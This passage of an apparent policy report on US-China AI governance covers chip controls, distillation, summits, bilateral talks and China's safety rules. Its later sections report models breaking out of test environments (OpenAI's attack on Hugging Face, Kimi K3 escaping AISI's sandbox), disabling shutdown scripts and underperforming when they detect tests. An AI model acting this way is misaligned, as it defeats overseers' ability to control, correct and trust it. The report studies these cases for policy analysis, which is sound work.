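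This calculation is crude, because national totals do not show how much computing power goes into a single training run, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Still, other factors are probably helping Chinese developers, and Chan lists more efficient models, smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad and distillation. Chinese developers save computing power by relying heavily on designs that use only part of the model for each word and on storing the model's numbers less precisely. They have not made up the difference with money. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

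### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models, whose terms of use restrict using them to build competitors.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is standard, but Chan cites reports by American developers of campaigns run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them, which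 ordinary customers don't do.

Americans who follow the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan agrees with them, arguing that distillation can improve a model only up to a point and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese companies' published work.

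In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value because a few well-chosen answers to hard problems can teach a model more than millions of easy ones. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs. Chinese developers could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

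Whether Washington needs an accord with China before slowing down depends partly on how Chinese models improve. If they improve mainly by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because there would be nothing new to copy, and Washington could hold back at little risk. If they improve mainly through China's own research, China would keep advancing during an American slowdown, so Washington would need a Chinese promise first.

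### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, four days before Trump met Xi, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), based on the State Department's announcement, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten signatories. Some reports list nine governments because the *Financial Times* list, as relayed by InternetUA, left out Singapore.

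The signatories agreed on a common way to identify "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" in the supply chain for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Sensitive technologies range from raw materials to know-how, and critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids and data networks. Five working groups, including one on security and resilience, are to turn this into practical cooperation.

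The AI supply chain security declaration is only political. According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, it creates neither a shared list of controlled technologies nor binding joint limits on exports to China. It is not a safety accord either, because the announced terms do not limit what any signatory may train.

China objected anyway. A foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed and exclusive "small circles", according to Guancha. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused Washington of blockading the AI supply chain and said a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. China weakens this complaint by using its own hold on rare earths in the same way.

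Before the signing, EU countries complained of vague definitions and a risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that France had earlier described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Even so, the United States finds partners more easily for protecting technology from China than for keeping the UN out of AI. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expecting to sign, whereas in February only Paraguay had joined Washington in voting against the UN's scientific panel.

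### Do the controls help or hinder an accord?

Supporters of the chip controls argue that the controls make it safer for America to slow down. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their present pace, American companies could pause for three months and still be ahead. With unlimited Nvidia chips, China might catch up before the safety work was done. Amodei's call for a slowdown that keeps the controls rests on similar reasoning. Scarce chips are also easier to count, which would help verify compliance.

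The controls also give Washington something to trade. The United States eased sanctions on China after Beijing promised in 1991 and 1992 to follow the missile export guidelines. The rare-earth truce of 2025 shows that both governments will still suspend restrictions in exchange for concessions. If Washington lifted the chip controls first, it could no longer offer to lift them in return for a Chinese commitment on AI.

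Opponents reply that the controls destroy the trust an accord needs, because a government whose rival has spent four years trying to hold it back will suspect any proposal to limit training, whoever drafts it. The November rule took effect on the day the two presidents met, which probably added to the distrust.

Chan gives the best support for the argument that the controls push China towards its own chips. Chan believes they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term, because Beijing now treats self-sufficiency as urgent. Once Huawei can supply most of what China needs, Washington will lose its bargaining power and its best way of estimating how many chips China has. China had already set a goal in 2014 of leading the world in chips by 2030, so the controls sped up an existing programme.

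The stag hunt from the earlier worked example shows how both sides can be right. In the higher-risk version, each government needed to be 75% sure of the other's restraint before it would hold back. Suppose that controls make it less bad for America to hold back while China races, so that this outcome is worth 3 to America instead of 1. With everything else unchanged, America would need to be only 50% sure. If the controls also make it worse for China to hold back while America races, so that this outcome is worth 0 to China instead of 1, China would need to be 80% sure. The same policy would then make restraint easier for America and harder for China, and an accord needs both governments to hold back.

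The bargaining argument is weaker in practice than in theory, because Washington has not used the controls to bargain over AI safety. Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a share of the revenue. The January 2026 rule bars Chinese buyers from putting the chips to military use and requires them to show adequate security procedures, but it does not require Beijing to make any commitment on AI safety. Since Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, offering more would probably not win significant safety concessions now. Offering newer chips or chipmaking tools might, but Congress would resist that most. The leverage is also likely to shrink as Chinese factories improve, so if Washington wants to trade the controls for a safety commitment, it has reason to do so soon.

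A specific offer would be the best test of the two arguments. Washington could offer licences for a fixed number of better chips in return for a promise it could check, such as testing models before publishing their weights. A serious counter-offer from Beijing would show that the controls have bargaining value. If Beijing turned down every offer, even generous ones, either it no longer needs the chips or it does not trust the seller, and the case for controls as leverage would be much weaker.

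The remote-access rule will provide some evidence, without any negotiation, of whether controls hold China back. If they do, the lag in Chinese models should grow during 2027, after the February deadline for existing data centres. A steady lag would suggest that Chinese developers have found other ways to keep up. But American companies are also trying to block distillation, so a growing lag would not show which measure had worked. If Chinese officials stopped discouraging purchases of the H200 and companies still did not buy it, that would suggest Chinese chips had become good enough for them.

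If the trust argument is right, China should cooperate less on safety after Washington tightens the rules. So far the record does not show this. China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026 with the main controls in place, and Bessent reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions from the meeting that coincided with the new rule. But China gives up little by making either promise, and neither limits its ability to train stronger models. There would be much stronger evidence that the controls are the obstacle if China refused to discuss limits on training until the controls were lifted, and then made real moves toward such limits once they were.

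## AI summits and the first US-China talks, 2023 to early 2026

China and the United States first endorsed the same statement on frontier AI at the Bletchley Park summit in England on November 1, 2023, two weeks after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Both governments also endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but almost nothing about safety remained in the text.

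### The dispute over inviting China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had to defend the invitation to China against members of his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak, according to *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023). Other critics, such as Japan, had a more tactical objection and wanted like-minded countries to reach a consensus first, as Huw Roberts explains in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*.

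Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy" for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. According to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*, his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field. Roberts, who also favoured inviting China, said that if, for example, other countries stopped their AI systems from helping people make biological weapons, but China had no part in the agreement, people could get the same help from a Chinese system. Participants in a discussion summarised in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* added that China would probably be shut out of talks at the OECD and the G7, and would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had started writing without it.

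Roberts's example looks better now than in 2023, because Chinese developers have since published models only months behind the best American ones. The summit did not test Truss's prediction, because the declaration contained no obligation that China could break.

Beijing also hedged, accepting the invitation but leaving room to withdraw at the last minute, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The day after the United States announced new chip controls, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures".

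Britain invited Chinese officials only to the first day of the summit. On the second day, "like-minded" governments and AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release, as Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Although China had helped to describe the dangers of AI, it was not part of this testing agreement.

### From catastrophe to access

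The Bletchley Declaration is still the clearest statement on frontier risk that both Beijing and Washington have endorsed at a summit. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. It also covers control problems, where a system does something its makers did not intend. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, which promised to study these risks together and develop their own policies in response, while accepting that national approaches might differ. No government agreed to restrict models or let others inspect them.

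The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced more precise language from fewer countries. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were linked goals (UK government, 2024). The summits' agenda began to broaden beyond safety with this declaration, although the ministers who met the next day went further on safety than anyone had at Bletchley.

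In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Examples included a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit. A government could have turned such thresholds into red lines by forbidding the release of any model that crossed them.

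China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. This is weak evidence that it objected to the content, because Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley as China had, are also missing from the Seoul list. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was among 16 developers that promised in Seoul to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise was voluntary, but no government at any of the four summits promised as much.

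The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, the joint statement's priorities included preventing a few companies from dominating the market, improving jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable. Safety appeared in a list of adjectives that also included "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The organisers also announced an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency.

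China signed the Paris summit's statement along with around 60 other countries, but the United States and Britain did not, RTHK (2025) reported. Beijing had sent a vice minister to Bletchley. To Paris it sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who offered to work with other countries on AI security. Britain cited its "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. A British government spokesperson also complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, instead used his speech to the summit to attack excessive regulation.

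The New Delhi declaration has more endorsers than the first press reports gave. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) listed them as 86 countries and two organisations. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. Some governments probably joined late. The 90 countries include China, the United States, Britain and Russia.

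The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley text uses "risk" or "risks" more than a dozen times. The New Delhi endorsers recognised that security in AI systems was important and spoke approvingly of "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of their declaration is about spreading AI through cheaper access to computing, training for workers and shared examples of useful applications, and all of its initiatives are voluntary.

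| Summit | Endorsed by | China | US | UK | Strongest safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study frontier risks together and write national policies to match |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Yes | No | No | Make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
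| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures |

The shift came partly from the addition of more countries. Most of those that joined after 2023 wanted access to AI more than rules for frontier developers, and governments expressed the same preference in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue. The hosts also had their own interests, as France was courting investors and India wanted poorer countries to share in the technology. But the additional countries do not explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris and agreed to a year later in New Delhi.

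The two texts differ in ways that probably mattered to the Trump administration. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be based on human rights and to avoid concentration in the market, which American companies dominate. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither and adds respect for national sovereignty. The United States could endorse it without accepting any criticism of its companies or a new role for an international body.

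### The Geneva talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, California, the previous November.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology officials, led the American delegation. The Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, also sent people, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, a diplomat who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

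A White House official told reporters before the Geneva talks that the Americans were not seeking any major deal, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. They wanted to compare approaches to safety, and they also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese side wanted the UN to lead global governance of AI and protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, according to its summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. Keaten and Chan (2024) point out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

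In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* article, four people who attended the talks say that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan says in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The article quotes only Americans on the talks, so it is one-sided evidence of what the Chinese officials thought. China's own summary records that both sides presented their views on risk, but a diplomatic summary would be unlikely to mention a delegation's lack of interest.

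The two governments never held a second round of talks. In August 2024, after 14 hours of meetings in Beijing, Sullivan said they were working towards one (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*). He says that before Trump took office in January 2025, he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue but found it not particularly interested.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel collapsed mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it, instead of institutions that could test a frontier model and had authority over its release. This is a little unfair to Chhabra and Center, who both worked mainly on emerging technology, according to a Project Syndicate commentary. But neither ran an agency that tested models, and if the Americans had brought someone who did, China had no obvious counterpart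 to send.

The change of president better explains why the talks ended, since a new administration that wanted them could have sent different people. But it does not explain why Biden's last eight months in office passed without another meeting. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency and expected a long process. The dispute over chips cannot have helped either. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship.

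### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the commitment in its own account of the meeting, but they did not sign a joint document. In mid-2026, Asia Society still described the agreement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

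Before the Geneva talks, Washington urged China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). China therefore had at least six months to consider the idea before Xi accepted the statement in Lima. Sullivan told reporters that Xi complained about export controls in his opening remarks there (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The chip dispute did not prevent the agreement, which required very little of China.

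The Lima statement rules out only a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which neither government is known to have wanted. News reports often describe the statement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. Command and control includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that interprets their signals and the networks that carry orders. A military could use AI in all of these and still leave the decision to launch to a person.

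### What the scientists agreed

Sunak also won support at the Bletchley summit for a regular scientific report, modelled on those of the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, agreed to lead it, and every country at the summit promised to nominate experts. An interim version of the **International AI Safety Report** came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the first edition's advisory panel.

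The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the available safeguards work. It describes disagreements among experts, for example about how likely a loss of control is, and makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rival governments to accept but also to ignore.

Governments have cited the report more than they have acted on it. The ministers in Seoul welcomed it as a shared basis of evidence and planned to work on thresholds, but the plan made no progress in Paris. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The report has been more useful as a common reference. AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* describes a 2026 article that uses the report's findings to argue that only China and the United States can lead the world to an effective system of AI governance.

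A separate group of scientists, meeting without their governments, was willing to say what AI should never do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought Chinese and Western researchers together in England in October 2023, then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

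- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

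The scientists showed that experts from both countries could agree on a list, which many people had doubted, but applying the list is harder. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI's models crossed the fourth line when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. They did not cause serious losses, but the line forbids the ability to cause them, and a model that can break into one company may well be able to do more harm to another. A treaty would need a test that settles such cases before a model is released, as well as tests for words like "unduly" and "substantially".

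The ministers' statement from Seoul, two months later, also mentions chemical and biological weapons, deception and models that copy themselves, though not cyberattacks. The ministers treated these as dangers to measure, whereas the scientists wanted to forbid them. The overlap does not prove that the ministers borrowed from the scientists, since safety researchers had been discussing the same dangers for years and some advised governments directly. Chinese scientists had helped write the red lines, but China did not sign the Seoul statement.

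Other unofficial talks have involved people closer to power. Diplomats call these "track two" dialogues because they run alongside the official track. While the delegations were meeting in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held more detailed talks in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in another such dialogue for seven years, discusses its value with Ryan Hass. People at these meetings can try out ideas that officials could not raise without committing their governments. Because the meetings are private, outsiders can almost never tell whether a particular idea reached a president.

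### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, so that governments would no longer depend on companies to test their own models. In Seoul, the EU and the ten countries whose leaders had met there agreed to coordinate this work, as set out in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). An international network of institutes and government offices first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the EU, Kenya and all of the ten countries except Germany and Italy, which did not join in their own right.

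The network's main task is to make test results comparable. In a first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how much differences in their testing methods affected the results. This work is necessary for an accord because governments that get different scores from the same model cannot agree on whether it has crossed a threshold.

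China has never belonged to the network, partly because it had no single institute to send. Asia Society notes that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, although Chinese research organisations formed a joint association in February 2025. But the lack of an institute cannot be the whole reason, because Australia was a founding member and did not announce its own institute until a year later. The network grew out of the "like-minded" group that had met on Bletchley's second day, and members would have been reluctant to share sensitive tests with Beijing.

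Despite China's absence, the British institute can still test Chinese open-weight models by downloading them. The absence matters more after the tests, because a Chinese regulator has no particular reason to accept a foreign score based on a method that no Chinese official helped to choose.

The American institute has also become harder for China to work with. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and asked it to assess foreign AI systems for security threats. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to Asia Society, CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, so serious talks would need it. However, its sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies make it hard to use as a diplomatic counterpart. CAISI also cannot stop developers from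 releasing a model, because all its agreements with them are voluntary.

### The American turn

Vance announced the new American position in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He suspected that established companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors. He objected to European rules that burdened American firms, and told other governments not to let authoritarian states into their information systems, an obvious reference to China.

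The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, extended these complaints to international organisations. The plan said that some of their efforts favoured burdensome rules and promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Three days later China released its own global action plan. In September Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

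Some of these reasons are better than others. Chinese companies have submitted proposals for surveillance standards at international bodies, and a large company can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than a new one. But the fear of burdensome rules does not explain the refusal to sign in Paris, because the statement had no legal force and no rules for developers. And nobody at the summits or the UN was proposing an agency with centralised control over AI.

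The belief underlying the official reasons is that the United States is in a race it has to win. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the *Los Angeles Times* in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all contest. A summit declaration is at best a distraction in such a contest, but if the policymakers are wrong about it, Washington gave up a forum in which China had already agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm.

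The administration supported at least one kind of international check. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The 1972 treaty that bans those weapons has no inspectors, partly because in 2001 the United States walked away from negotiations to create an inspection system.

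## China's own rules, terms and organisation, 2023 to 2026

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, before the European Union or the United States had any. They mostly control what AI services may tell the public. Chinese officials also warn that AI might escape human control or help people make weapons. These warnings have grown more specific each year, but they appear in guidance that companies do not have to follow. If China joined a treaty on frontier AI, it would therefore have to accept duties that it does not yet impose on its own companies.

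### What Chinese law requires

The main rule is a set of "interim measures" for companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not call for the overthrow of the government.

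A 2024 technical standard sets numerical tests for these duties. A developer keeps one bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and tests the model on a random sample of at least 300 from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss China at all. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, and personal or commercial rights. Developers should also watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the standard sets no test for any of these. Political requirements have since spread further through China's AI standards, according to research cited in *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China.

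The interim measures do not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese company could have a similar accident with a model it never had to register. CAC's register also could not show whether Chinese companies were complying with a limit on training.

Beijing can get its largest companies to act quickly. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a regulation on AI companions that CAC and four other agencies issued on April 10, 2026. Any platform hosting such chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users must now submit a security assessment. Before the rules took effect on July 15, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all withdrew the feature that let users create these chatbots, according to the newsletter AI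 Under Heaven.

That took about three months. The lack of a binding rule on frontier dangers therefore looks like the government's choice rather than an inability to enforce one. The comparison is limited, though, because a regulator can check from a phone whether a company has closed a chatbot feature, while a training run is much harder to observe and worth far more to the company.

The government has been cautious about new laws on AI itself. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that CAC did not rush to issue further binding rules after those on generative AI, but kept its influence through technical standards. A broader law may follow.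 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on one.

Chinese regulators have come closest to a rule on loss of control in their May 2026 guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more ordinary ones such as data tampering.

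### Three versions of one framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official account of AI's risks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes it under CAC's guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024.

| Version | New on loss of control | New on catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
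| 2.0, September 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a guiding principle | More on weapons knowledge and on abuse of open-source models |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken out of tests; AI has begun to improve itself | Agents could launch cyberattacks by themselves; governments should study shared norms for "catastrophic risks" |

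None of the framework's three versions is binding. TC260 presents the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), as a way to build consensus and carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had launched the year before. The second version added a system for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks.

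Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a benchmark that regulators may use in supervising companies (interview in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). It may therefore carry more weight than its legal status suggests, because companies take a risk by ignoring it. TC260 also wrote the 2024 standard on generative AI, which began as guidance and later became a national standard.

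In 2024 the standards committee TC260 listed loss of control under ethics, as something that might happen one day. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps this long-term scenario but also lists unauthorised behaviour among the flaws of today's models. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also describes a case in which models broke out of a closed environment to improve their test scores and entered real systems outside. The committee names no company, but the last case closely matches OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face.

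The preface goes further and describes AI as already showing signs of speeding up its own development through models that improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of that development will exceed human control. The same concern leads some American developers to ask for pacing.

TC260 draws a different conclusion from it. The framework's opening principles make innovation the "first priority" and recommend regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products with some tolerance for mistakes. They also commit China to studying shared norms for catastrophic risks. Such a norm could become a red line, but TC260 does not propose one or suggest slowing down.

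The committee is fairly even-handed about open and closed models, even though Chinese developers rely heavily on publishing weights. It complains that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards in closed models. It also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open ones, and that a developer cannot repair every copy after release. Those two problems are the main American objection to Chinese open-weight models, and they appear here in a document that China's own regulator guided.

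Some of the AI risks that Chinese officials fear come from the United States. The framework lists export controls as a risk to AI safety, because "individual countries" could cut off supplies of chips and software. The day before the framework came out, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Fear of American hacking tools could lead Beijing to favour an accord that restrains them, or to build better ones itself.

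The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials often use it to include political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones. This is a good reason not to treat the number of times a Chinese document mentions safety as evidence. The difference in meaning does not account for the examples in the third framework, though, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem under any political system.

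### What companies promise and who tests them

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release and be more open about risks. The commitments did not include a promise to withhold a model that was too risky, which Zhipu AI had made in Seoul that May.

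Companies can also volunteer their models for testing. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, invited them to register models for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). It planned to run the tests in June and July, publish the results and issue certificates. A company that expects to fail can choose not to register, so the certificates will tend to make the industry look safer than it is.

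The testing most relevant to an accord takes place at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's assessment of the most serious dangers. Across its reports, the laboratory has tested models for manipulation of people, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion with other models, and help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It uses "red lines" for outcomes nobody should accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. These are close to the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul without China, so experts from the two sides could compare them.

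*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, cites the laboratory's approach as evidence that both countries are moving towards testing models before release. The laboratory wrote the approach with Concordia AI and does require such tests, but it is not a regulator and cannot make Alibaba or Moonshot run them.

The results so far are mixed:

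- In late 2025 a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.
- Concordia AI's own monitoring for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).
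- In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the closed environment in which Britain's AISI was testing it.

The second finding applies beyond China. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the monitoring began with 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Kimi K3 case resembles what OpenAI's models did a month earlier, though AISI's test caught it. This evidence shows that Chinese models now have the same problem as American ones, and that outsiders can find it when the weights are public. It does not show that Chinese models are harder to control.

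Two developers seem to have become more careful since then. Concordia AI's September headlines include a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and its late October headlines include new curbs on using Kimi for cyberattacks. A staged release gives defenders time before everyone has the model. The curbs are less reliable if they are built into a model whose weights are public.

### China's terms for an agreement

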